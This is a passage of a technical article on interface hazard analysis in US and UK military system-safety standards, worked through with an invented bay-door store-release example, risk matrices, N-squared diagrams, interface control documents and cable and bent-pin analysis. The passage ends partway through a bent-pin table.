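# Interface hazard analysis in military system safety, and its application to language models

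## System safety in defence: hazards, risk and interfaces

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could injure people or destroy property, and tries to deal with them while the design can still change. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines the aim as acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. The aim is not to remove all danger, which would be impossible for organisations that buy weapons.

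Interface hazard analysis is the part of system safety that deals with the interfaces between elements of a system, including people. Forces, electrical current, data, orders and duties pass across these interfaces. Harm can result from what passes, or from what fails to pass, even when the elements on both sides meet their specifications.

The American standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the amendment mainly added wording on civilian harm. The British counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), whose cover now prints the number as 00-056. MIL-STD-882E has a short mandatory core of definitions and process, followed by a list of numbered tasks, including hazard analyses, that a government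 customer can write into a contract. If the contract names no task, only the core is binding. Def Stan 00-56 instead sets duties on contractors and lets them choose their analytical methods, provided they can justify the choice. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since the American core also imposes duties and nobody can write a British safety case without analysing hazards. Still, MIL-STD-882E is the better guide to which analyses exist, while Def Stan 00-56 is the better guide to what a contractor must ultimately be able to show.

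### The bay-door example

This example and its figures are invented. An aircraft carries a store in an internal bay ("store" is the military word for anything an aircraft carries and can release, such as a bomb or a fuel tank). Six elements are involved in releasing it: the pilot, the mission computer, the stores management computer, the bay doors, the release rack that grips the store, and the store itself. The pilot presses a button, and the mission computer passes the request to the stores management computer. That computer looks up the latest position report from the doors. If the report reads "open", it commands the rack to release the store.

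The doors report their position every 0.5 seconds. A closing door enters the store's path 0.3 seconds after it starts to move. Suppose a door starts to close just after reporting "open". From 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the door is in the way but the most recent report is still "open". A release command in that interval passes the check, and the store hits the door. The dangerous interval is actually somewhat longer, because a store needs time to fall clear. A store released at 0.2 seconds may hit the door on the way down.

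If closings start at random points in the reporting cycle, four in ten leave an interval of this kind, and its average length over all closings is 0.04 seconds. A fault that brief could go unnoticed through a great deal of testing. It is also hard to call it a fault in either subsystem, because the doors send a report every 0.5 seconds and the stores management computer checks the latest one, as their specifications require. Def Stan 00-56 calls this kind of trouble "the undesired impact of normal functions" and tells contractors, especially system integrators, to consider it.

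### From cause to mishap

In MIL-STD-882E, a *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A *mishap* is an unplanned event or series of events that causes death, injury, illness, damage or loss. A *causal factor* is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. *Risk* combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. A *safeguard*, which the standard calls a "mitigation measure", removes the hazard or, failing that, makes the mishap less severe or less likely.

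These terms form a chain. In the bay-door example, the causal factor is a position report up to half a second old, which the release logic treats as current. The hazard is that the rack can release a store while a door is in its path. The mishap is the collision and any resulting harm to the aircraft and the pilot. A safeguard's effect depends on where in the chain it acts. In a safety supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the Department of the Air Force (2026) has analysts record each hazard as a source, a mechanism and an outcome. According to the supplement, a safeguard aimed at the mechanism generally lowers probability, and one aimed at the outcome generally lowers severity.

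Beginners often record a causal factor, such as "door report arrives late", as the hazard. But a hazard can have several causes, and a stuck sensor or a crossed wire could also produce a false "open". A team that logs only the late report will fix it and close the entry, while the other causes could still lead to the collision. The same supplement requires analysts to assess the risk of the hazard rather than of the failure. This suits interface work well because a hazard can exist when nothing has failed, as in the bay-door example.

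The British standard Def Stan 00-56 uses "accident" where the Americans use "mishap", and it defines an accident as covering only events that kill or injure someone. A store that wrecks a door but hurts nobody is therefore a mishap but not an accident.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E sorts mishaps into four severity categories. Meeting any one criterion in a row is enough.

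| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more work days | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
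| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability has six levels. The wording in the second column is binding unless a programme gets formal approval for its own. The numbers in the third column are only examples, taken from an appendix.

| Level | Over the life of one item | Example band |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | 1 in 10 or more |
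| B Probable | Will happen several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | None |

Level F is for hazards that the designers have removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a mishap to that level.

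A matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a risk level.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

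A store that strikes a bay door could bring down the aircraft and kill the pilot, so the severity is Catastrophic (1). If the analysts judge the collision unlikely but possible in the life of one aircraft, the probability is Remote (D). The code is then 1D and the risk is Serious. An authority of the right rank must formally accept the risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must also agree. "Low" appears only in the Negligible column, so a mishap that could kill stays at Medium even when it is Improbable. To get below Medium, the designers have to remove the hazard or reduce the mishap's severity to Negligible.

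The probability rating is the scheme's weak point, because a probability needs a denominator and the standard lets each programme choose one, such as the life of an item, flight hours, missile firings or miles driven. This choice can affect the risk rating more than the engineering does. If a collision has a chance of 1 in 100,000 per release, the example bands make it Remote. If the fleet makes 100,000 releases in its service life, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%, which the same bands make Frequent. The risk rises from Serious to High although the aircraft has not changed. The Air Force supplement treats a hazard probability with no stated exposure period as meaningless, and requires analysts to give one in hours, events or years of service.

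Labels also vary from place to place, because the standard permits approved local versions of the matrix. Arnold generally uses Medium for risks that MIL-STD-882E rates Serious, and Low for those it rates Medium or Low. Two organisations comparing ratings across an interface should therefore compare severity and probability before labels, if they compare labels at all.

### The order of preference for safeguards

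MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards from most to least effective, and a programme should use a lower-ranked safeguard only when the higher options are not feasible or not enough. The most effective is a design choice that removes the hazard. For example, carrying the store under the wing removes the risk of it hitting a bay door, but the aircraft loses the benefits of an internal bay.

The next choice is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe. The doors could report every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.5. A report of movement would then arrive at least 0.25 seconds before the door reached the store's path. This would greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because gravity alone moves a falling store only about 30 centimetres in that time, which may not take it past the doors. The choice after that is an engineered feature or device that interrupts the sequence,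 such as a lock that holds the doors open from the moment the computer accepts a release request until the store has gone.

The bay-door example shows why warning devices rank only fourth. A cockpit light that came on as a door began to move would give the pilot 0.3 seconds to see it and hold back. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. An example is a rule against releasing within two seconds of any door movement. The standard advises against relying on such measures alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards because people make errors. The Air Force supplement gives the probability of human error in safety-critical work as 0.001 to 0.1, so where a human action is the main safeguard, analysts may not rate the mishap below probability level C. On the MIL-STD-882E matrix, a Catastrophic mishap at level C is a High risk, so the two-second rule alone could not reduce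 the bay-door hazard even to Serious.

Def Stan 00-56 has a similar ranking: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective equipment, and finally monitoring. It calls for a combination of measures. The two countries differ more on when to stop reducing risk. The American text calls for the lowest acceptable risk that cost, schedule and performance allow. British policy calls for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". For risks that are tolerable but not trivial, this means reducing them until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Neither ranking specifies how much mitigation is enough for a given cell of the risk matrix. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a road-vehicle standard for military systems, criticises the American text for providing few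 safeguards matched to particular risk ratings.

### Kinds of interface

MIL-STD-882E requires hazard identification to cover system interfaces, including human interfaces, and Def Stan 00-56 separates technical interfaces from organisational ones. Dividing interfaces further into six kinds is useful in practice, although neither standard lists them.

A *physical* interface is one of contact, fit or shared space. Examples are the rack's hooks on the store and the volume of air that the door and the falling store both pass through. The second is easy to miss because nobody designed it as a connection. An *energy* interface carries power, heat or radiation, wanted or not, such as the current to the rack or a radio transmitter's field that reaches the rack's firing circuit. A *data* interface carries information, such as the door report. A *command* interface carries an instruction that makes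 the receiver act, such as the release command. The distinction matters because wrong data does harm only through something that acts on it, whereas a wrong command acts at once. The pilot's button and display are a *human* interface. An *organisational* interface lies between the company that makes the doors and the company that writes the release software. The Ministry of Defence's *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018) advises that contracts or internal agreements should define each party's safety responsibilities and how the two managements will deal with each other.

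A single connection can be more than one kind of interface. The door report is a data interface between two subsystems and, if different firms built them, also an organisational interface. Def Stan 00-56 warns of misunderstandings where technical and organisational boundaries coincide. In the bay-door example, the door maker knows about the 0.3 seconds and the software firm knows how its program uses the reports, but only someone who knows both facts can see the hazard.

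Interfaces also differ in where they lie. An interface *inside* a system joins two of its elements, and whoever is responsible for the whole system can, at least in principle, change either side. An interface at the *outer edge* joins the system to something that others control, such as a ground station that sends the aircraft target coordinates. The designer often cannot change the far side and has to work from assumptions about it. Def Stan 00-56 requires contractors to record these assumptions, along with those that others may make about their product. Its examples are the maximum electromagnetic field strength, connector materials and data delay.

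The interfaces that count as internal depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. The door report is internal for the aircraft's integrator, but it comes from outside for the firm that supplies only the stores management computer, and that firm has to get its assumption about the report's age from somebody else. Both standards count personnel among the possible elements of a system, so the pilot is one of the six elements in the example, and the analysis has to cover what passes between the pilot and the machine.

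## The subsystem, system and system-of-systems hazard analyses of MIL-STD-882E

In MIL-STD-882E, the analysis that covers an interface depends on where the interface lies. Task 204 covers the inside of one subsystem, Task 205 the connections between the subsystems of one system, and Task 209 the connections between separate systems. Tasks 202 and 208, which begin before a detailed design exists, and Task 301, a safety report, are also relevant to interfaces. For each task, the contractor does the work and records the hazards in a log that the standard calls the hazard tracking system.

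An appendix to MIL-STD-882E lists the programme phases in which each task applies. Tasks 204, 205 and 209 do not apply while officials are comparing possible solutions. They generally apply during technology development and engineering development, and later whenever the design changes.

### Before a detailed design exists

Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, starts from the proposed design and the best available data, including mishap records from similar systems. The contractor must consider 20 possible contributors to a mishap. Item e of these reads, in full, "Interfaces and controls". Item f adds interfaces to other systems if the system will belong to a network or a system of systems.

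Item j, on software, is more specific. It covers software from other contractors and requires design criteria to control safety-significant commands and responses. Its examples of what can go wrong are inadvertent commands, missing commands, and commands or responses with the wrong timing or magnitude. The criteria then go into the software and hardware specifications. Task 202 also produces a first risk rating for each hazard and a list of possible safeguards.

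In Task 208, the functional hazard analysis, the contractor breaks the system down to its major components and describes what each one does, what each interface connects, and what passes in and out of it. For each subsystem, component and interface, the analyst considers loss of function, degraded function, malfunction, and functioning at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The analyst then traces each of these to its next effect and to the final mishap. The results include a list of safety-critical functions, a rating for the software that performs them, and requirements for the designers.

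Task 208 comes closest of the six tasks to an interface-by-interface method, and guide-word methods develop the same idea much further. Task 208's weakness for interface work is that it starts from "the safety consequences of functional failure or malfunction", so it can miss a hazard that arises while everything functions normally.

### Inside a subsystem and between subsystems

In Task 204, the subsystem hazard analysis, the analyst works from the specification and design of one subsystem, including its software and any bought-in parts. The analyst checks that the subsystem meets its safety requirements and looks for failure modes, human errors and timing errors. The analyst also examines the functional relationships between components, but only within the subsystem. The task's one link to the rest of the system is the requirement that the contractor make sure somebody analyses any system-level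 hazards attributed to the subsystem. An interface hazard can enter a subsystem analysis this way, but only after someone has found it and attributed it to that subsystem.

Task 205, the system hazard analysis, takes the integrated design as its input. It covers software, commercial products, equipment that the government supplies, and people, whom the analyst must treat as components that receive inputs and initiate outputs. The contractor reviews the relationships between subsystems under seven headings. The first two are compliance with requirements and hazards that earlier work missed. The other five matter more for interfaces:

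- c. Independent, dependent and simultaneous events, including failures of safety devices, common causes, and "system interactions that could create a hazard".
- d. Degradation of a subsystem or of the whole system.
- e. Design changes that affect subsystems.
- f. Effects of human errors.
- g. The contribution of hardware and software events, such as improper timing; whether the design meets its requirements; and whether the safeguards have introduced new hazards.

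The analysis produces recommended actions and a report that describes the subsystem interfaces, the methods and the assumptions. If a separate team is writing the software, the contractor has to follow that team's work as it develops. If a hazard needs a software change, the contractor reports it to the government's program manager and asks the manager to direct the developers.

### Between systems

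MIL-STD-882E defines a system of systems as a set of interdependent systems that are related or connected to provide a given capability. Under Task 209, the contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems are combined, and must trace each one to its location in the architecture and to the interfaces, data and stakeholders involved.

This tracing is the most useful part of Task 209, and no other task requires it. It identifies both the connection and the parties who may have to act. It fits awkwardly with Task 106, which requires the hazard log to record at least the system and, where applicable, the subsystem, but not the interface. A contractor who builds the log to that minimum will have to add fields for the tracing.

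The text of Task 209 fills little more than a page, compared with more than two for Task 205, although the connections Task 209 covers are usually harder to analyse.

| | Task 205 | Task 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships to review | Seven headings | None listed |
| Technique | Program manager must approve the contractor's choice | Government may specify one; no approval step |
| Software from a separate team | Contractor must follow its development | No provision |
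| Design changes | Contractor must update the analysis as necessary | No provision |
| Tracing of hazards | No provision | To locations, interfaces, data and stakeholders |
| Safeguards | Contractor recommends them and checks for new hazards | Contractor recommends them and verifies that they work |

The short text of Task 209 has some justification. Systems of systems vary a lot, and a contractor often lacks the design data for the other systems, so a long list of duties might be impossible to fulfil. The missing update clause is harder to defend. Separate programmes change their systems at different times, and a software release that the contractor had no part in can make an analysis out of date. The appendix recommends Task 209 for design changes, but it is only guidance.

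The government also has to identify the systems that make up the system of systems. If officials leave a ground station off the list, the contractor has little reason to analyse the link to it.

Task 301, the last of the six, requires the contractor to write a safety assessment report before a test, operation or the next contract phase, or at the end of the contract. Item g of the report's contents is "Recommendations applicable to hazards located at the interface of the system with other systems." This gives a contractor a formal way to pass on a hazard that it cannot fix alone. The report comes late, though, and Task 301 does not require the owner of the other system to reply.

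### The bay-door fault under each analysis

The bay-door fault is a good test of these tasks. Door reports come 0.5 seconds apart, but a closing door takes only 0.3 seconds to reach the store's path.

Under Task 204, the analyst for the doors might find a sensor that can stick or a door that can close without a command. But neither that analyst nor the one for the stores management computer has a reason to object to the reporting interval, because each subsystem meets its specification and each analyst sees only one side of the interface.

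A better requirement could change that. Suppose the analysts on Task 202 considered an untimely release command and wrote the rule "release only if the latest report reads open". The fault would then be part of the specification. If they had written "release only while the doors are open", the analyst on Task 204 would have to show that a report up to half a second old proves that the doors are open now, which it does not. A subsystem analysis can therefore expose an interface hazard, but only if someone thought about both sides of the interface when writing the requirement.

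Under Task 205, one analyst has both figures and can do the arithmetic. Let T be the interval between reports and c the time that the store needs to fall clear of the doors. In the worst case, a door starts to close just after one report and the computer commands the release just before the next. The store is then clear T + c seconds after the door started to move. Ignoring delays in the electronics, the design is safe only if

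T + c < 0.3 seconds.

The design fails with T at 0.5, however fast the store falls. Suppose also that the store must fall one metre to clear the doors (another invented figure). This takes about 0.45 seconds under gravity alone, so no reporting rate would be fast enough. The designers would have to lock the doors open during a release or push the store out.

The analyst would then apply the same headings to the lock. Item c covers its failure. Item g covers new hazards, such as the one created if the lock holds the doors open until the store has gone. A store that sticks on the rack will then leave the aircraft to land with its doors open. Under item f, the analyst would consider what a pilot might do in that situation.

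None of this is certain to happen, because Task 205 contains no instruction to compare a reporting interval with the speed of a door. The references to system interactions in item c and "improper timing" in item g suggest such a comparison, although "improper timing" is slightly misleading here, since both subsystems keep to their specified timing.

Task 209 would normally not cover the fault, because it exists within a single aircraft. It would cover a similar fault in the link to a ground station, such as an aircraft attacking the old coordinates after the station has corrected them. But if the government buys the store under a separate contract and treats it as its own system, the collision involves two systems. A contractor working on Task 205 could then reasonably leave the hazard to Task 209, which might not be in any contract.

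### The optional-task problem

If a contract names no task, the contractor must follow only the standard's definitions (Section 3) and general requirements (Section 4). A contractor who ignored interfaces altogether would still be in breach, because paragraph 4.3.2 requires hazard identification to cover them.

But the paragraph doesn't set out a method, list the relationships to review or require a separate report on interfaces. In the bay-door case, a contractor could list the door report as an interface, note that both sides meet their specifications and plausibly claim to have complied, and the government would have trouble proving otherwise.

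The appendix treats the tasks as optional. It advises programmes to consider complexity, cost and expected risk, rank the tasks by priority, and roughly estimate the time and effort each will take. Officials can then choose the tasks that fit the schedule and budget. This is sensible for a small purchase such as a field generator, which hardly needs a system-of-systems analysis. In a complex purchase, interface analysis is easy to cut because officials have an estimate of what Task 205 will cost but cannot know which hazards it would reveal. Even a contract that names Task 205 may exclude specific hazards or areas.

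A buyer can reduce the problem by adding standing requirements of its own. The Space and Missile Systems Center, which bought space systems for the Air Force, did this in *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019). It issued the first version in November 2012, about six months after MIL-STD-882E appeared. Such requirements make practice more consistent within one organisation but help less when an interface joins systems from two buyers.

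### How the wording changed

The earlier MIL-STD-882A, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), required interface analysis by default. The detailed requirements in the body of the standard included a system hazard analysis, which examined the subsystem interfaces. This analysis applied unless a government office chose to delete it from a contract.

In the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or MIL-STD-882C, the analyses were by then numbered tasks for officials to select, with a fallback rule for contracts that named none. The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, dropped the task descriptions. MIL-STD-882E restored them in 2012 at the request of government and industry, and added Tasks 208 and 209.

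The 1977 and 1993 editions both required analysts to review how the safety of a subsystem or the whole system might degrade "from normal operation of another subsystem", which describes the bay-door fault exactly. The matching item in the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, is item d of Task 205, which omits that phrase and mentions only "Degradation of a subsystem or the total system." Item c is still broad enough to include hazards that involve no failure, but an analyst working down the list no longer finds a line specifically about them, and these are the hazards analysts most need to be reminded of.

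MIL-STD-882E omits other useful text from earlier editions. The 1977 edition listed sneak circuit analysis among its techniques. This is a search for hidden paths and conditions, in hardware or software, that cause unwanted functions or block wanted ones even though no component has failed. Task 205 now lists no techniques. In the 1993 edition, Task 203 required contractors to identify hardware and software interfaces that might contribute to hazards and to designate them as safety critical, an instruction that is missing from Task 203 in MIL-STD-882E.

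The 2012 edition covers more kinds of interface than the 1993 edition did. Task 205 now names human interfaces and the interfaces of commercial products, and Task 202 has an item on networks. However, the 2012 edition directs less attention to normal operation.

Change 1, the amendment of 27 September 2023, made little difference to interface analysis. The list of changes that Hales presented a month later includes nothing on Tasks 204, 205 or 209. The amendment defined civilian harm and added "Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) requirements" to those that a programme must identify and pass down to its suppliers. The Pentagon plan behind these additions called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort an attack after launch.

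Hales also lists a rewording of paragraph 4.1, part of the standard's core, to make it contractually binding. The tasks are still optional under the scope statement in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry for the amended standard.

The civilian-harm text raises a question about where the outer boundary lies. Two Defense Department officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), argue in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that engineers must think of the civilian environment as a system of systems because urban services depend on one another. Task 209 does not obviously extend that far, because its definition covers systems connected to provide a capability, and a town's water supply is not connected to a missile for that purpose.

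### Revision F

A joint working group of the armed services has been considering the standard's future since 2021. The law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards when this is lawful and practical, so the group first looked for a replacement. It identified 31 candidates and set ten essential criteria. According to Hales, only GEIA-STD-0010, from the engineering society SAE International, looked viable. The group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, it had too little guidance on hazard analyses for hardware, software and people, and its requirements were not contractually binding.

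The Defense Standardization Council, which oversees such decisions, then asked for two more pieces of work: a formal enquiry to standards bodies and a study of the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The technical team began the gap study in May 2023 and expected it to take two or three months. In their October 2024 briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) put the number of gaps at 62, each with a proposed correction. The team had also assigned priorities, and the voting members had six meetings scheduled between August and October to discuss the results. The enquiry to standards bodies had still not gone out. The briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether the brevity of Task 209 is one of them.

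Revision F can proceed only if the working group recommends keeping and revising the standard and the Council approves. The Air Force would then prepare F in increments, and the next increment would be revision G.

MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have replaced MIL-STD-882E by 1 May 2026. The Arnold supplement that the Department of the Air Force issued on that date still cites MIL-STD-882E, and the September 2023 amendment is the newest entry in the document history on GlobalSpec's catalogue page for an older issue, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996). On this evidence, a programme that wants an interface analysis still has to write the 2012 tasks into its contract by number.

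## Listing the interfaces: interface control documents and N-squared diagrams

An analyst can check an interface for hazards only if somebody has listed it. The tasks in MIL-STD-882E call for a review of interfaces but do not explain how to list them. Two tools from systems engineering help. An N-squared diagram is a grid for finding the interfaces, and an interface control document (ICD) sets out the technical details of each one. Engineers use both mainly to make parts fit and work together, so a safety analyst has to look for what the diagrams and documents leave out.

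Listing the interfaces starts from a description of the system and its boundary. *Interface Management*, a section of NASA's current systems engineering handbook, adds the organisation chart and the contracts as sources, since dividing the work also creates interfaces. It recommends going through the plan for operating the system and noting where each flow starts, where it ends and what triggers it.

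### The N-squared diagram

Robert Lano introduced the diagram in *The N2 Chart*, a booklet from the 1970s. NASA included it in the 1995 edition of its *Systems Engineering Handbook*, in an appendix taken from a 1990 guide by the Defense Systems Management College. NASA has since moved the guidance to a companion volume.

For N elements, the analyst draws a grid of N rows and N columns and writes the elements down the diagonal. The remaining cells are for what one element passes to another. An element's outputs go in its row and its inputs in its column, according to Vitech's *N2 Diagram*, a help page for a modelling tool.

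Each row has N − 1 cells off the diagonal, so the grid has N(N − 1) directed cells, which is 30 for six elements and 132 for twelve. *Entropy Metrics for System Identification and Analysis* (Simpson and Simpson, 2014) also uses the count of N − 1 per row. The elements can be anything an analyst can name, including a language model and its tools.

Filling in the grid for the bay-door example exposes a gap in the story. The column for the doors needs a source for the commands to open and close, and so far there is none. Suppose that the mission computer sends them at the pilot's request, and that the rack reports whether it still holds the store. ("Stores computer" is short for the stores management computer.)

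| To pilot | To mission computer | To stores computer | To doors | To rack | To store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PILOT** | Release button, door switch | – | – | – | – |
| Door and store status | **MISSION COMPUTER** | Release request | Open and close commands | – | – |
| – | Door and store status | **STORES COMPUTER** | – | Release command | – |
| – | – | Position report | **DOORS** | – | Shared space |
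| – | – | Store held or gone | – | **RACK** | Grip |
| – | – | – | Shared space | Weight | **STORE** |

Twelve of the 30 cells have an entry. The mission computer's row shows that it commands the doors to close but sends the stores computer only release requests, so the stores computer gets no signal that the doors are closing until their next report. One possible safeguard is to send the close command to the stores computer too, so that it could block a release before the doors moved. This would not help if a door moved without a command.

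An analyst who worked from wiring drawings would leave both "shared space" cells empty. Lalli, Kastner and Hartt (1997), in NASA's *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control*, warn that an interface can involve parts that never attach to each other, such as equipment that moves through the space of other equipment.

The bay-door hazard spans four cells that form a loop, and no single cell shows it. The doors report to the stores computer, which commands the rack, which releases the store, which falls into the space it shares with the doors. NASA's 1995 handbook marks such loops with a circle. An analyst who follows each loop and works out how long it takes to complete has a good chance of finding the timing fault, which they would probably miss by reading the cells one at a time.

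Empty cells need checking too. The cell from the pilot to the rack is empty because the pilot should be able to release a store only through the two computers. If the aircraft has an emergency jettison handle wired straight to the rack, the cell should list it, because the handle lets the pilot release a store without any door check. In NASA's diagrams a blank means that there is no interface, but a cell that nobody has examined is also blank. Putting a dash in cells that were checked and found to have no interface distinguishes the two.

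The grid also omits interfaces with any element not listed on its diagonal. The bay-door grid leaves out the electrical supply, the hydraulics that move the doors and the ground crew who load the store. Adding one element for "everything outside" would account for these and create 12 more cells. Vitech's tool displays external inputs and outputs for the same reason.

Some engineers leave out direction. Lalli and colleagues draw a grid for 12 pieces of orbital equipment and mark the cells with letters for electrical, mechanical and supplied-service interfaces, without distinguishing inputs from outputs. This reduces 132 directed cells to 66 pairs, which is reasonable for a first pass, but hazard analysis needs the direction because a false release command to the rack and a false "store held" report from the rack cause different kinds of harm.

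### What an interface control document fixes

An ICD is the agreed technical description of an interface, binding on both sides. Lalli and colleagues divide its contents into four categories:

- *Electrical and functional*: signals, cables, shielding, data formats, timing and protective devices.
- *Mechanical and physical*: size, shape, mass, alignment, loads and heat conduction.
- *Software*: protocols, message structure, the order of events, and the detection of and recovery from errors.
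- *Supplied services*: electrical power, communications, fluids and the surrounding air.

For software, NASA's *Interface Design Description* requires the format of each data element down to the individual bits. A simpler test, from a 2016 presentation to the systems engineering society INCOSE, is whether each side knows the characteristics of both systems at the boundary, what crosses it, and through what medium, such as a bolt, a wire or a pipe.

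The owners of both sides of the interface approve the technical content, and the next level of management then signs the document. Engineers call this *baselining*. Lalli and colleagues recommend doing it early, once the drawings contain 10% of the necessary information, so that both sides work from the same official version. The document lists each missing item as a "void", with the name of whoever must supply it, a due date and, where possible, limits on the eventual value. It should be about 80% complete at the preliminary design review and 99% near the critical design review, the last major check before production. Safety analysts should read the list of voids closely, because somebody may be basing a design on a guess about any of the missing items.

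A custodian, preferably independent of both sides, maintains the ICD. An interface control working group handles disputes. The project organisation normally chairs it, and its members must have the authority to commit their organisations. Reviewers have 30 working days to comment on a draft and two weeks to respond to the proposed resolution of comments. If they have had proper notice, the custodian can treat silence as agreement. This lets work continue without a reply, but nobody can tell from the silence whether a reviewer checked the interface for safety or never opened the draft.

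The parties may not keep to an agreement just because they signed it. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a Defense Department handbook on configuration management, calls for both parties to have legal responsibility, because good technical agreements can break down under financial pressure.

Any participant can request a change to a signed ICD. The custodian then circulates a notice with the old wording, the new wording and the reasons, and the parties review it as they reviewed the original. Where an interface needs approval from all sides, NASA requires it to be unanimous. The request form that Lalli and colleagues describe has ten items, including cost and schedule, but none covers hazards. A safety representative sits on the project's configuration control board, which reviews major design changes. A programme would still benefit from adding an eleventh item on hazards, because a change that looks trivial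 to the people making it, such as a slower reporting rate, can undo a safeguard on the other side of the interface.

### From an ICD entry to a line for hazard analysis

Each entry in an ICD specifies something that one side of the interface must provide and the other relies on. To analyze an entry for hazards, the analyst asks what would happen to the receiver if the entry were not met, and what could happen even if it were. A set of INCOSE slides on interface design advises engineers to ask for the "worst thing that other elements could do to you" and to defend against it. The table shows this analysis of the entries for the position report, with invented values.

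| ICD entry | Agreed value | Line for hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Report on pin 4, 28-volt supply on pin 5 | A short between the pins looks like a constant "open" |
| Format | 1 for open, 0 for anything else | A sensor sticks at 1 while the doors are closed |
| Units | "Open" means a hinge angle of 80 degrees or more | At 80 degrees, a door is still in the path of a wide store |
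| Timing | One report every 0.5 seconds | A door closes just after a report of "open" |
| States | After a restart, the doors repeat the last stored position | The doors move during the restart and the report is wrong |

All five are causal factors for the same bay-door hazard. The factors involving units, timing and states involve no breach of the ICD. Analysts can question data and commands more systematically by using guide words such as "late" or "omitted".

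The timing line depends on how long a door takes to reach the store's path. The ICD gives the reporting interval but may omit this number, because it describes the doors themselves. Lalli and colleagues found that the information needed to control an interface rarely made up more than half of an ICD. They want interface control to stop at the interfacing elements and, with rare exceptions, to leave out their internal workings. This sensibly keeps documents short and usable, but an editor who followed the advice could easily cut the one figure that reveals the hazard. The safety analyst should therefore ask the owner of each element how fast the element can change, whether or not the answer goes into the ICD.

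### Cable failure matrices

Analysts have a more complete procedure for cables than for any other interface. It comes from the Space and Missile Systems Organization's *Methodology for System Safety Analysis* (SAMSO STD 68-8B, 1977), an Air Force standard that requires each contractor to produce a *cable failure matrix* for every cable assembly within its equipment. The matrix replaces a full fault analysis of the cables, because engineers already know how cables and connectors fail.

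The analyst begins with a table that lists each wire's function, the pins at both ends, its type, size and shielding, and its worst-case voltage and current. The voltages and currents come from the latest interface control drawings, so an error or omission in a drawing becomes an error or omission in the safety analysis.

The next step is to draw up a matrix of the shorts that bent pins could cause in each connector. It includes only shorts that the length, size and spacing of the pins allow. A bent pin can touch an immediate neighbour or pass between its neighbours to an outer pin, and some pins can touch the metal case. The standard treats pins of 8 gauge or thicker as too stiff to bend onto another pin, although a thinner pin can still bend onto them. Identical connectors need only one matrix.

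The analyst then examines the bundle of wires between the connectors. A wire can short to another wire, short to a shield, or break. Under the standard, analysts assume that any wire can short to any other in the bundle unless the two never run side by side. The standard's example is a cable with seven wires and a seven-pin connector at each end. If all seven wires run together, there are 21 possible wire-to-wire shorts and seven possible breaks. Analysts must also note differences in insulation and shielding, which make some shorts more likely than others.

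The most important faults then go into the equipment's main fault hazard analysis, many of them as *commanded failures*, in which a device works correctly but receives a wrong input. The standard's example is a safe-and-arm device, which keeps a weapon from going off before it should. Power reaches the device's motor by mistake, and the device arms.

A contractor who finds such a fault often cannot tell how serious it is, because the consequences occur in someone else's equipment. The Space and Missile Systems Organization therefore provides a "marginal flag", which the contractor puts beside any effect that is not a grave hazard in its own equipment but could become one in the complete system. The contractor responsible for integrating the safety analyses then investigates. Task 204 of MIL-STD-882E, the subsystem hazard analysis, would benefit from such a flag.

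### A worked bent-pin analysis

Pins usually bend when somebody reconnects a cable. According to Lectromec, a laboratory that tests aircraft wiring, a pin may fail to line up during routine maintenance, and the force of joining the connector's two halves then presses it against other pins. The following invented connector, between the stores computer and the rack, has two rows of three pins.

| Left | Middle | Right |
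|---|---|---|
| A: power, 28 volts | B: release command | C: return to ground |
| D: "store held" signal, 5 volts | E: return to ground | F: spare, no wire |

The rack releases the store when 28 volts reach pin B. Suppose a bent pin can touch the grounded case and any neighbouring pin, including diagonal ones, but not a pin two places away. The analyst marks each possible short with an X, using only the half of the grid above the main diagonal because a short between A and B is the same as one between B and A.

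| | B | C | D | E | F | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
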